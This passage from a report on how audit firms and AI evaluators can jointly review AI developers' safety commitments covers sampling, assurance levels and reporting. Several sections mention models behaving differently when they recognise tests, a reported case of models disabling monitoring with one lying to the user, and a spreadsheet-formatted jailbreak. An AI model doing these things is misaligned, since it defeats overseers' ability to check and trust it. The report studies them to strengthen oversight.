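Structural sources cover how the company intends to govern itself. They include public statements, organisation charts, board minutes, signed statements from managers, interviews with senior executives and earlier internal reviews. Homewood and colleagues rate none of them above medium for confidentiality. In the example, these sources could prove that the committee exists and who sits on it, but probably not that it saw the results before any particular release. They take little effort to collect, because most are electronic documents and a few senior people can answer the requests. A Big Four firm can assess them without domain experts, so a company that offers nothing else has little reason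 to pay for a specialist.

Procedural sources show how the company puts its policies into practice. They include process documents, internal reports on experiments and incidents, approval emails, request tickets and interviews with the people who run each process. Their confidentiality is low or medium, although tickets can expose personal data or trade secrets. A reviewer can use these sources to trace a single event. For example, an email might prove that the committee approved a release on 3 March, and an internal report might show which results the committee had by then. The general firm should lead the examination of these sources, but the specialist should read the reports on experiments.

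To get closer to daily work, reviewers can use operational sources. They can interview ordinary staff, sit in on meetings, read working messages or do a walkthrough, which means following one piece of work from start to finish and recording who is responsible at each step. A walkthrough might reveal that the committee usually receives the results ten minutes before it votes, which an approval email would not show. Working messages and walkthroughs are highly confidential, while staff interviews are moderately so. The general firm can lead most of this work, but the specialist should interview the testers, since an accountant may not notice when an answer about methods is evasive. Outside experts are a low-confidentiality source in this tier and deserve more use. For example, if a company claims to have consulted an outside biologist, the reviewer can ask the biologist.

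Technical sources include evaluation results, monitoring systems, system logs, the reviewers' own tests, and details of a model's design and weights. All are highly confidential, except for access to a model that the public can already use. These sources give the strongest evidence because the reviewer can check a safety claim against data from the system instead of relying on the company's description. Examining them also requires expertise and computing power that an audit firm may lack, so the specialist should lead, except in checking that logs are complete and unaltered, which is familiar work for an audit firm's IT staff.

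Homewood and colleagues' "more ambitious" approach adds an evaluation firm but limits the reviewers to structural and procedural sources and staff interviews. The specialist could criticise a written account of a biological test and try the public version of the model, but could not see the original results or rerun the test on an unreleased version. A company that pays for a specialist should probably also provide evaluation results and let the reviewers run tests, even if it withholds everything else in the technical tier.

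| Task | Lead | Support |
|---|---|---|
| List every model and version in use, including internal ones | General firm | AI specialist looks for missing versions |
| Read minutes, charts and signed statements | General firm | None needed |
| Trace each release from first test to approval | General firm | AI specialist reads the reports on experiments |
| Sample routine controls, such as access approvals | General firm | AI specialist identifies the riskiest kinds of access |
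| Interview managers and staff about how decisions happen | General firm | AI specialist suggests questions |
| Interview testers about their methods | AI specialist | General firm compares the answers with the records |
| Check that system logs are complete and unaltered | General firm | AI specialist explains what the logs should contain |
| Read evaluation results and transcripts | AI specialist | General firm selects which runs to read |
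| Rerun tests and attack safeguards | AI specialist | General firm confirms which version is under test |
| Examine a model's design or weights | AI specialist | General firm records what the specialist could see |

The list of models comes first because, if it is wrong, both firms could do every other task well and still be wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when reviewers treat a sound conclusion about one part as a conclusion about the whole. Reviewers may examine a low-risk public model while staff use a riskier internal one with broader permissions. They may test one configuration before the company switches on a new tool or relaxes a filter. Or they may find that the public service is secure while the weights are stored on a poorly protected server. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without any of the public service's safeguards.

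### What a sample can prove

For a control that operates thousands of times a year, auditors usually check a random sample. Suppose a manager must approve every request for access to model weights. If 5% of requests lacked approval, the chance that *n* randomly chosen requests were all approved would be 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 requests and 4.8% for 59. So if 59 randomly chosen requests were all approved, the reviewer can state with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all requests lacked approval.

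If one sampled request lacks approval, the reviewer needs a larger sample to reach the same conclusion. At a true failure rate of 5%, the chance of finding at most one failure in *n* requests is 0.95ⁿ + *n* × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹. This is 5.2% for 92 requests and just under 5% for 93, so the reviewer needs 93 requests.

The reviewer should choose between these plans before starting. A reviewer who checks 59 requests, finds a failure and then checks another 34 gives the control a second chance to pass. If the true failure rate is 5%, this raises the chance of passing from 5% to about 7.5%. The larger sample is fairer to a careful company. If only 1% of approvals are missing, the company has a 76% chance of passing with 93 requests, compared with 55% with 59.

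Even after a pass, the failure rate could be just under 5%, which would mean almost 200 of the 4,000 requests lacked approval, and a thief may need only one. A sample of any size will also miss requests that the company left off the list, so the general firm should compare the list with the system's own access records.

Major releases are too few for random sampling. Suppose a developer released six models in a year and skipped the biological test for one of them. A random sample of three releases would have a 50% chance of missing the failure, and even a sample of five would miss it one time in six. With fewer than 20 releases, reviewers would have to examine all of them to get the chance of missing a single failure down to 5%. Releases also differ in importance, so an average failure rate is of little use if the one untested model is the most dangerous.

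Examining all six releases would show what happened that year, but not how reliable the process is. A process that failed 39% of the time would still produce six clean releases in a row about one time in 20. If all six were clean, the reviewers could report that the company kept its promise for every release that year, but they would need other evidence, such as a walkthrough, to judge whether it was likely to keep doing so.

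Sampling is even less suitable for measuring how a model behaves under attack. Suppose a specialist picks 59 harmful requests at random and the model refuses them all. That result supports a claim about similar requests, but attackers search for whatever works rather than choosing at random. If one attempt in 10,000 gets past the safeguards, the specialist has a 99.4% chance of seeing no failures in 59 attempts. An attacker who automates 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, and can then reuse the wording that worked. The specialist should therefore report how long it tried, what access it had and what methods it used, and should not infer a failure rate from finding no failures.

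### AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that links reviewers' access to the conclusions they can draw. The conclusions in the table are adapted from their examples.

| Level | Access | What the reviewer can conclude | What could escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model through its ordinary interface, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; an organisation chart and signed statements | Standard tests over a stated period found no sign of a particular dangerous ability | Abilities that take more skill to draw out; practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
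| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to a model's internals; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; safety cases; staff interviews | The company's tests gave the results it reported, and it followed its release process for this model | Problems in areas the reviewers did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | The company made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware |
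| AAL-4, very high | Records across all hardware that reveal tampering; several independently chosen teams; inspections at short notice | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even if it was trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in the cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best that existing practice had achieved, and recommended it as the minimum for advanced AI. They recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and expected it to be achievable by mid-2026 with investment in common methods and in protecting companies' secrets. The two highest levels were not yet feasible. They estimated, with what they called very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 engagement would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and take a few weeks to a few months. An AAL-2 engagement might cost $1 million or more and take several months, and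 the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year.

A compliance review needs something close to AAL-2. At AAL-1, the reviewers mostly have to accept the company's account of what it did, so they can report on the model but have little basis for saying that the company kept a promise. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's tests, read its decision records, interview staff from several departments and confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. This work needs the skills of both firms. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor take responsibility for the work and bring in subcontractors for fields such as biosafety.

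The AAL names could mislead readers who know accounting. ISAE 3000 has no "moderate" level, and its two levels depend on how far the reviewer has reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion. The AALs depend more on what the reviewer could see and whether the company might be lying. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 "limited assurance" but acknowledge that an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. A lead reviewer could use the AAL to describe the evidence, but should take the level of assurance from the accounting standard.

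At the two lower levels, reviewers assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. They can catch carelessness and, at AAL-2, selective reporting of favourable test results. They would probably miss a model trained in secret, because finding one would require a full account of how the company had used its computing power. The general firm could look for clues in electricity bills and purchases of computing time, but these would be hard to interpret without better records than AAL-2 provides.

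### Protecting the company's secrets

The deeper levels of access require a company to trust outsiders with information that its rivals would pay for. Homewood and colleagues list safeguards used in other industries. A company can vet reviewers as it vets new employees, give each reviewer access only to the files they need, and log every file they open. For the most sensitive documents, it can use a reading room, escort visitors, and check equipment in and out.

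Buyers and sellers of companies use "clean rooms", which isolate sensitive information, and "clean teams", whose members can see it but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI. A joint review could let two evaluators study a model's design on the developer's premises and share only their conclusion with colleagues. But the lead reviewer has to judge whether the specialist's work is adequate, which is hard to do from a conclusion alone. Someone from the audit firm would therefore need to join the clean team, at least long enough to question the evaluators about their methods.

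Reviewers also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model to pass. The testing environment should therefore prevent the developer from watching. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer chip, may eventually keep each side's secrets from the other. OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

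The terms that Transluce accepted at OpenAI show how such protection can limit the evidence. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will work on site for six weeks from early December, on devices that OpenAI provides. OpenAI must approve each person and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It can also request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information from the report. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and it will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. But it cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, including those withheld from the public.

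Some information is both a trade secret and evidence about risk. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, cites a person familiar with the talks who said this overlap causes disputes and redactions. For example, Anthropic withholds model architecture even from METR because it considers the risk of a leak high, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated by Hindustan Times. Yet the architecture can affect how much of its reasoning a model writes out, and reviewers use that reasoning to look for deception. A clean team could examine the architecture for this purpose only and report whether the written reasoning was still useful for detecting deception, without describing the design.

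Legal penalties protect the company better against leaks by accountants than against leaks by evaluators. An accountant who leaks a client's secrets can lose their licence, but most evaluators don't have one. With those evaluators, the company has to rely on its contract and on their wish to be invited back.

### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) states that full access does not stop models from behaving differently when they recognise a test, an effect that earlier work with OpenAI demonstrated.

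Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks of a certain kind, but recognises 80% of test tasks as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would then see a failure rate of only 2%, and a sample of 59 tests would have a 30% chance of showing no failures. The sampling arithmetic would be correct for the model's behaviour in tests, but the company's promise is about its behaviour in use.

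The specialist can look for hidden abilities by running realistic tests, reading transcripts and using access to the model's internals, but none of these methods is certain to work.

Reviewers can also study what the model did when nobody was testing it. The general firm could draw a random sample from the logs of real use, and the specialist could judge the model's conduct in each case. This division would suit both firms' skills, and the model would be less likely to have identified the situation as a test. Access may be difficult because Anthropic does not let METR see customer data, and the transcripts that OpenAI has promised Transluce come from training and evaluation runs. Staff use of a model inside the company is a more promising source, and Apollo Research's four-month pilot will cover it. But these logs can only supplement a biological test, because few employees will ask a model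 for help with a pathogen.

The logs may also have gaps. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems while carrying out tasks. In one, GPT-6 Astra reportedly lied to the user about it. A reviewer who finds a gap in the logs therefore has to consider the model as a possible cause, along with staff and ordinary faults.

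### Employees who hold back

Interviews can reveal problems that nobody wrote down, if employees are willing to talk. Some may stay silent because they fear retaliation or legal trouble. Homewood and colleagues also mention staff who expect nothing to change if they speak up, and teams that keep a "code of silence". They cite a study in which people could act dishonestly as a group when they shared a reward. At an AI company, that reward might be a successful release or a higher price for everyone's shares. Employees who expect reviewers to read their messages may also move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record.

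Companies can offer private interviews and anonymous surveys, protect whistleblowers, and explain exactly what a confidentiality agreement allows staff to tell a reviewer. METR has proposed that developers allow private staff interviews. The reviewers should choose the interviewees themselves. Anonymity is hard to provide in a small team. If only three people ran a biological test, their managers could probably guess which of them had criticised it. The reviewers could interview all three, and should avoid reporting any detail that only one of them knew.

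The general audit firm has more practice interviewing staff, but staff may speak more freely to a specialist who understands their work. Sending one interviewer from each firm would make technical evasions easier to catch, though it might make a nervous employee more cautious.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak and Balesni linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators.

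Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, quotes him as writing that OpenAI told him verbally that it had fired him for the way he had communicated with METR. He said it gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to third-party safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, and he denied sharing any. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her over access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get the company to remove it.

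OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. Its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They added that the breach of trust went beyond what the three fired researchers had described in an open letter. OpenAI told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not give further details of what they had done.

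The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks of a 1 September article in The Information, which claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the article "confused". The company's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had contracted to help with the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said that it had not approved Signal for this purpose, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice". Greenblatt denied giving confidential information to The Information, and all three researchers denied sharing any with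 outsiders.

Outsiders cannot settle this dispute from the public evidence. Both accounts may be true, since an employee could cooperate with evaluators in good faith and still break a rule about how to do it. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

Whoever is right, other employees may become more reluctant to talk to outsiders. If they do not know which conversations could get them fired, they have good reason to avoid all of them. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties, and Wang said she worried that staff would be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on". However, both are in dispute with OpenAI, and nobody has published a survey of its staff.

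Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff can interact with auditors, which would help both sides. An auditor would have trouble defending disappearing messages, because they delete evidence that could clear an employee as well as evidence of a leak. But staff will say little on a channel their managers can read. The reviewers could keep the records themselves and release them only if a committee of independent directors found good reason to suspect a leak. The contract could also require the company to tell that committee before disciplining anyone for contact with the reviewers. If the company then dismissed someone the reviewers had interviewed, the lead reviewer could ask the directors why and decide how far to rely on later interviews.

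## Combining two sets of findings in one report

The two firms produce different kinds of findings. The general assurance firm compares what the company did with agreed criteria, so it can usually give a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the responsible officer approved a release before launch. The AI specialist estimates what models can do, with a margin of error for each estimate, and may also have found failures it was not asked to look for. To write one report, the firms have to decide which estimates show a broken commitment and where to put findings that no commitment covers.

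### An invented case

Suppose a company released eight models last year, and its safety framework makes three promises about biological weapons. First, a named officer will approve each release after seeing the test results. Second, testers will draw out each model's full ability. Third, any model that can solve at least 30% of the practical problems that usually stop a novice will get stronger safeguards before release. The testers measure that percentage on a sample of 200 problems.

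The general firm finds the approval records in order for all eight releases. The specialist reads the methods behind all eight tests and reruns the tests of the three most capable models. Two reruns match the company's figures, but for the sixth release the company recorded 36 correct answers (18%) and the specialist gets 66 (33%). The company's testers were short of time and allowed the model one attempt at each problem instead of their usual ten. The general firm confirms from the logs that the other seven tests allowed ten.

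The company clearly understated the model's capabilities, but it is less clear whether the model crossed the threshold. If the 200 problems are a random sample of those that stop novices, the 95% confidence interval around the specialist's figure runs from about 27% to 40%, which includes the threshold.

While setting up the rerun, the specialist also notices that the released model, which normally refuses dangerous questions, answers them when they are in a spreadsheet. The framework's safeguard commitments apply only to models that reach 30%, so no criterion covers this fault.

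The company therefore kept its first promise all eight times and broke its second once. Nobody can tell whether it kept the third. The approval of the sixth release is also less reassuring than it looks, because the officer relied on a figure that was too low.

### Four forms of conclusion

Under ISAE 3000, a reviewer's conclusion can take four forms. The form depends on whether the reviewer found a breach or lacked evidence, and on how far the problem extends. A problem is material if it could change the decisions of people who rely on the report.

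| Form | When it applies | What would lead to it in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | The reviewer has enough evidence and finds no material breach | The methods are sound and all three reruns match the company's figures |
| Qualified | A breach or a gap in the evidence is material but affects only part of the subject | One test understated one model |
| Adverse | Breaches are material and pervasive | The testers allowed only one attempt in all eight tests |
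| Disclaimer | The gaps in the evidence are so wide that the reviewer cannot conclude | The company withholds its test methods and forbids reruns |

The right conclusion here is qualified, and the firms need each other's work to reach it. The specialist found the error, and the general firm checked the logs and confirmed that the same shortcut did not affect the other tests. Even one faulty test in eight is material if the model might help a novice make a weapon.

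The report should also explain the two reasons for the qualification separately, because readers can't tell from the word "qualified" alone that one is a known breach and the other is unresolved. The company broke its promise to draw out the model's full ability, but it is unclear from the evidence whether the company was obliged to put stronger safeguards on the model.

The result would change if the framework had contained no promise to draw out a model's full ability. The understated test would then be a weakness rather than a breach, and if further testing put the model clearly below 30%, the reviewers could give an unmodified conclusion. ISAE 3000 allows a longer report with detailed findings and recommendations, as long as the reviewers keep them separate from the conclusion. The understated test would belong among those findings, as the spreadsheet fault does in either version of the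 case.

A disclaimer can look milder than an adverse conclusion, so a company that expects an adverse conclusion has a reason to withhold evidence. Under ISAE 3000, a reviewer who lacks evidence on one point but knows of a material breach on another must describe both, which limits this tactic. A reviewer can also withdraw from the engagement, but then outsiders may never learn why.

### What readers would miss under each contract

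If the general firm leads and hires the specialist as a subcontractor, its conclusion might read: "Except for the biological test of the sixth model, and any safeguards that model should have had, the company complied in all material respects." A paragraph below would give the two scores. Readers get one answer on compliance and know who is responsible for it, since the lead cannot pass that responsibility to its expert. But they learn only what the lead chose to include. The lead might leave out the spreadsheet fault because no criterion covers it, or shorten "27% to 40%" to "about a third", which would make it look as if the model had definitely crossed the threshold.

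In a joint opinion, both firms might sign the same sentence. The specialist could then refuse to sign until the report included the confidence interval and the spreadsheet fault. But readers would not see how the firms agreed on the wording. The specialist might have wanted an adverse conclusion because it had lost confidence in the whole testing team, while the general firm thought one faulty test needed only a footnote. A "qualified" opinion would then be a compromise, but it would look like a shared judgement.

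Under separate contracts, the general firm might write, "The responsible officer approved all eight releases after receiving the test results." The specialist might write, "We estimate that the sixth model solves 33% of the problems, compared with the 18% that the company reported." Both sentences are true, but neither shows that the company broke a promise. Someone who saw only the first report would think the company had passed, and the company could advertise that report without mentioning the other.

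The best arrangement for readers is probably for the lead firm to attach the specialist's full report to its own, with any redactions marked. The lead firm's report connects the specialist's findings to the company's promises, and readers can check whether it represents those findings fairly. The contract has to require this from the start, because the company is unlikely to agree to it after seeing an unwelcome result.

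### Showing limits, redactions and disagreements

Desai warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. She thinks executives choosing AI suppliers need to know which safeguards an assessor examined and what it excluded. The limits should therefore appear next to the conclusion. In the invented case, the report should state that the specialist reran three of the eight tests and that the review covered biological risk but not, for example, cyberattacks.

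Redactions are harder to disclose, because describing the removed text can reveal what it said. Homewood and colleagues note that readers may suspect a company of using redactions to hide bad results. The firms can mark where each redaction falls, state what kind of information they removed and at whose request, and say whether the missing text would change a reader's view of the conclusion. METR can already comment publicly on redactions under its embedded agreement with Anthropic. The company under review has good reason to remove the laboratory problems and the prompts that drew out the answers. It has much less reason to remove the two scores, and it should have no power to remove the word "qualified".

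The company will want to respond before publication. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving it structured opportunities to correct factual errors, while preventing it from unduly influencing the conclusions. If the specialist had miscounted the correct answers, the specialist should correct the number. If the company instead argues that no novice would make ten attempts at each problem, it is disputing the method, and the firms can print its objection beside the unchanged finding.

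European Union law on company accounts offers a model for handling disagreement between the two firms. Joint auditors who cannot agree must each give their opinion in a separate paragraph of the audit report and explain why they disagree. A joint AI review could do the same and also state what evidence would settle the matter. For example, if the specialist suspects that the results of the other five tests are also too low, rerunning those tests would show whether it is right. Under a lead-firm contract, the lead makes the final decision, but it should disclose that its expert disagreed. Otherwise readers will assume that the specialist supports the conclusion.

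### What to publish and what to delay

Homewood and colleagues describe four levels of disclosure. First, a company can keep a review private, which protects its reputation and may make staff more open, but gives outsiders no assurance. Second, it can announce that a review took place, with or without the overall result. Nuclear power plants do this with peer reviews whose findings stay confidential, and technology companies advertise a SOC 2 report but show it only to people who sign a confidentiality agreement. Third, it can publish a summary, ideally written by the reviewer so that the company cannot select only the flattering parts. Fourth, it can publish a detailed report with planned repairs. This gives the company the strongest reason to make the repairs, but the report may damage its reputation or take months to approve internally.

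In the invented case, announcing only that the review took place would be accurate but misleading, because most people would assume that the company had passed. A company that announces a review should at least disclose the form of the conclusion.

Different readers can also receive different amounts of detail. Homewood and colleagues suggest that governments could see detailed results and reassure others that the reviews are reliable, much as they do after examining banks. But a company may be less candid if it expects an official to read everything.

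After a breach, the company can carry on, delay certain actions until it complies in a few key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. These actions might include training a model, using it internally, releasing it or publishing its weights. Carrying on causes the least disruption, which may make a first review easier to accept, but it gives the company little reason to fix anything. Waiting for compliance everywhere puts the most pressure on the company, but it could delay a release because of a missing signature on a minor document, and it may encourage rushed fixes.

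Delays for findings in key areas seem the most sensible choice, if the company names the areas and the actions before the review begins. In the invented case, if capability testing were a key area, the company would not release its next model until it had corrected its procedure and the specialist had checked the correction. Homewood and colleagues would let the company count only the findings it agrees with. This is a serious weakness, because a company could avoid a delay by disputing the finding. Independent directors could decide such disputes instead.

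Delaying the next release also would not affect the sixth model, which is already in use. The company could add the stronger safeguards to that model now and remove them only if a larger test put it clearly below 30%.

### A yearly review and a model every few weeks

A company can commission reviews when it likes, at fixed intervals, or after events such as a planned release or a serious incident. If it chooses the timing freely, it can pick a moment when it expects to do well. With fixed dates, outsiders know when to expect the next review, but staff may behave better around those dates. Homewood and colleagues point out that a review before each release turns this "review-time behavior" into an advantage, because staff are then most careful when it matters most. But companies will resist reviews that can delay a launch, and problems can go unnoticed between events.

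Yearly reviews are standard in many industries, but AI companies release models much more often than once a year. OpenAI went from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.6 Sol between February and June 2026. A company that releases eight models a year at even intervals releases one every six and a half weeks. If the reviewers reported three months after the end of the year, the average release would already have been in use for about nine months. The sixth model would have been available for nearly seven months with its understated score, and the company would have released two more models that the review did not cover. Three months is not unusually slow, since METR took longer to review Anthropic's section on automated research.

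A conclusion can also go out of date without a new release. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, the software around it or how people use it can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one no longer holds. For example, the specialist's figure for the sixth model could lapse if the company trained the model further or gave it a tool for searching scientific papers. The finding that the officer approved the release in September would remain true because it concerns a past event.

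They propose periodic deep reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, further reviews after major changes, and automated monitoring of the parts that change fastest. In a joint review, the specialist could test each major model before release and give the board the results immediately, and the yearly report would then combine them. This would cost more than one annual visit, so the company might limit the tests to models that are clearly more capable than their predecessors.

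### The three packages

Homewood and colleagues combine their options into three packages. A company can mix them, although some choices depend on others. A control framework, for instance, usually needs more detailed evidence than organisation charts and board minutes provide.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four and evaluation firm | Big Four and several kinds of domain expert |
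| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, with staff interviews | All four tiers |
| Assessment | The framework's text as written | Light control framework | Comprehensive control framework |
| Disclosure | Announcement that a review took place | Overall result in public; summary to key stakeholders in private | Summary in public; detailed results to key stakeholders in private |
| After a breach | No delay | Delay until compliant in a few key areas | Delay until compliant in a broader set of key areas |
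| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist package suits a company that cares most about low cost, secrecy and freedom to act. In the more ambitious package, these have roughly the same weight as expertise, firm findings and outsiders' trust. The comprehensive package puts the quality of the review first, but reviews are still yearly because Homewood and colleagues doubt that more frequent ones would justify their cost. They think leading developers could manage either the minimalist or the more ambitious package in their first review.

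The packages would produce very different reports on the invented case. Under the minimalist package, a Big Four firm reading charts and minutes could not discover that the sixth test was too easy, and the public would learn only that a review had taken place. Under the more ambitious package, the evaluation firm might read in an internal report that the testers had allowed one attempt instead of ten. It could criticise the method but could not measure the error without rerunning the test. Only the comprehensive package includes the test that produced the 33% figure.

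### What the board committee should receive

The Accord's third layer calls for an external "auditor or evaluator", but its fourth has the board committee receive reports from "internal and external auditors and evaluators", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal. A company with both kinds of reviewer should therefore give the committee both sets of findings, not only the lead reviewer's summary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* interprets the fourth layer as a way to stop safety from remaining a purely technical matter within the engineering department. The committee must also ensure that the company fixes the problems, so it needs enough detail to judge the fixes.

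The committee should get the full conclusion, the specialist's report, the list of redactions and a record of any disagreement between the firms. Management should add a plan that gives each repair an owner, a deadline and someone to check it. Brundage and colleagues would send boards the unredacted report, but the directors probably don't need the biological problems themselves. Sharing those would create a risk without helping the directors decide anything.

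Much of the published advice to boards is for companies that use AI, but some of it also applies to developers. Legara (2026), in *What boards should demand from AI*, distinguishes between a risk assessment, which a company does itself, an independent audit, and the assurance conclusion that follows the audit. A committee should ask which of these it is reading, since a developer's own risk report, however thorough, is only a risk assessment.

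Many boards would give this work to their audit committee, which already oversees cybersecurity at 78% of the companies covered by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025). Its members know how to question an accounting firm but may have trouble questioning a model evaluator. The Forum suggests that boards consider how directors keep their knowledge of AI up to date, for example by consulting experts. The committee should also meet each firm separately, without management present, so that the specialist can explain anything the lead left out.

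In the invented case, the directors might ask the general firm why the testers were short of time and whether the officer knew they had shortened the test. They might ask the specialist how likely it is that the model can solve more than 30% of the problems, and what it would take to find out. Management would have to explain why the model should stay on sale with its present safeguards and what it has done about the spreadsheet fault. EIN Presswire's *How Boards Can Lead in a World Remade by AI* recommends that management define who is accountable before AI produces a bad outcome, so the committee should already know which executive has to answer.

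Delaware law also expects directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a board-level reporting system, as Mondaq's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* explains. A committee that receives a qualified report should therefore record its decision and follow up on the repairs.

The committee could also publish its response. Yoshino and Lemos (2026) argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that an overseer should be able to require a company to reply publicly even to non-binding recommendations. They are members of the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 to oversee its platforms independently, so they are recommending a feature of their own institution. The idea would still work well here. If the specialist recommended ten attempts in every future test and the company settled on five, the company would have to give a reason in a published reply, and next year's reviewers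 could check whether it had kept to five.

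## Who answers for a wrong conclusion

Reviewers will sometimes pass a company that has broken its commitments. Homewood and colleagues warn that an inaccurate review can create a false sense of security. This may be worse than no review, because customers or ministers who would otherwise have asked questions no longer do. With two reviewers, it is also harder to tell who made the mistake. Each can blame the other, and each may have worked less hard because it expected the other to catch whatever it missed. Economists call this free-riding.

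### When two reviewers catch less than one

Suppose a careful reviewer catches a breach 70% of the time. If two such reviewers work independently, both miss it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so together they catch it 91% of the time. But if each relies on the other and its own rate falls to 40%, both miss it 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. The pair then catches it 64% of the time, less often than one careful reviewer, even though the company pays two fees. To do better than the single reviewer, each has to keep its own rate above about 45%.

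A second reviewer can also add less than expected when both work hard. Suppose the company hides one breach in five from both firms, and each firm catches 87.5% of the others. Each firm still catches 70% of all breaches, but together they catch only 79%, because neither can find the hidden ones.

These figures assume that both firms check the same thing. In a joint AI review, an accountant usually can't find what an evaluator misses, so much of the work has no second check. Some breaches, such as a test of the wrong version of a model, take both firms to find. The table shows how often the pair would catch each kind of breach, assuming each firm does its part independently.

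| Kind of breach | Each firm succeeds 70% of the time | Each firm succeeds 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Either firm could find it alone | 91% | 64% |
| Only one of the firms could find it | 70% | 40% |
| It takes both firms to find it | 49% | 16% |

A general firm working alone would catch none of the breaches in the bottom row, so hiring the specialist still helps there. But reduced effort also does the most damage with these breaches, and adding a second signature does nothing to prevent it.

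Sharing the loss from a missed breach can give firms a financial reason to test less, even if neither is lazy. Suppose a missed breach would cost the reviewers $10 million in damages and lost business, and an extra week of testing costs $100,000 and makes a miss 1.5 percentage points less likely. The week saves $150,000 on average, so a reviewer who bears the whole loss will pay for it. If two firms share the loss equally, an extra week saves each firm only $75,000, so neither will pay for one alone. If the general firm bears 80% of the loss, it saves $120,000 and will pay for its own extra week, but the specialist saves only $30,000 and will not.

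A lead reviewer that bears the entire loss has a reason to pay for the specialist's extra week, even at the full price of $100,000. This is a good argument for making one firm responsible for the conclusion, but it holds only if the lead knows which extra test is worth buying.

### A model of a large firm and a small one

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014) modelled free-riding in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, the first theoretical study of joint audits. In a joint audit of company accounts, two firms work separately at the same time and sign one report. The model compares a large firm working alone, two large firms, and a large firm paired with a small one, and measures quality by the precision of the evidence the auditors gather. It assumes that a large firm can improve its evidence at lower cost than a small one and bears a larger share of the consequences of a mistake,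 such as lawsuits and lost reputation.

Under these assumptions, two large firms gather evidence as precise as one large firm would, for a lower fee. A large firm and a small one gather less precise evidence than the large firm would alone. They also charge less in total than the large firm would alone if the small firm is almost as efficient and the large firm bears most of the cost of mistakes. Deng and colleagues leave out the fixed cost of coordinating two firms, which could make joint audits more expensive in practice.

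The mixed pair resembles a Big Four firm working with METR or Apollo Research, but the first assumption does not fit. For a test of biological risk, the small specialist can produce good evidence far more cheaply than the accounting firm, which may be unable to produce it at all. The assumption about losses from mistakes is more plausible, because a small organisation has less money to lose in court. But one bad report could end a specialist's career in evaluation, while a Big Four firm would still have thousands of audit clients. The model therefore does not show that a joint AI review would be worse than a review by a Big Four firm alone. It is more relevant to work that both firms could do, such as reading incident reports or interviewing managers, where each could leave the effort to the other.

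### What happened in real joint audits

France has required joint audits of listed companies since 1966. Denmark had a similar rule from 1930 to 2005, but by 2009 only 19 of 182 Danish companies had more than one auditor. Most companies evidently did not think a second firm was worth paying for, although they may care less about finding mistakes than their investors do.

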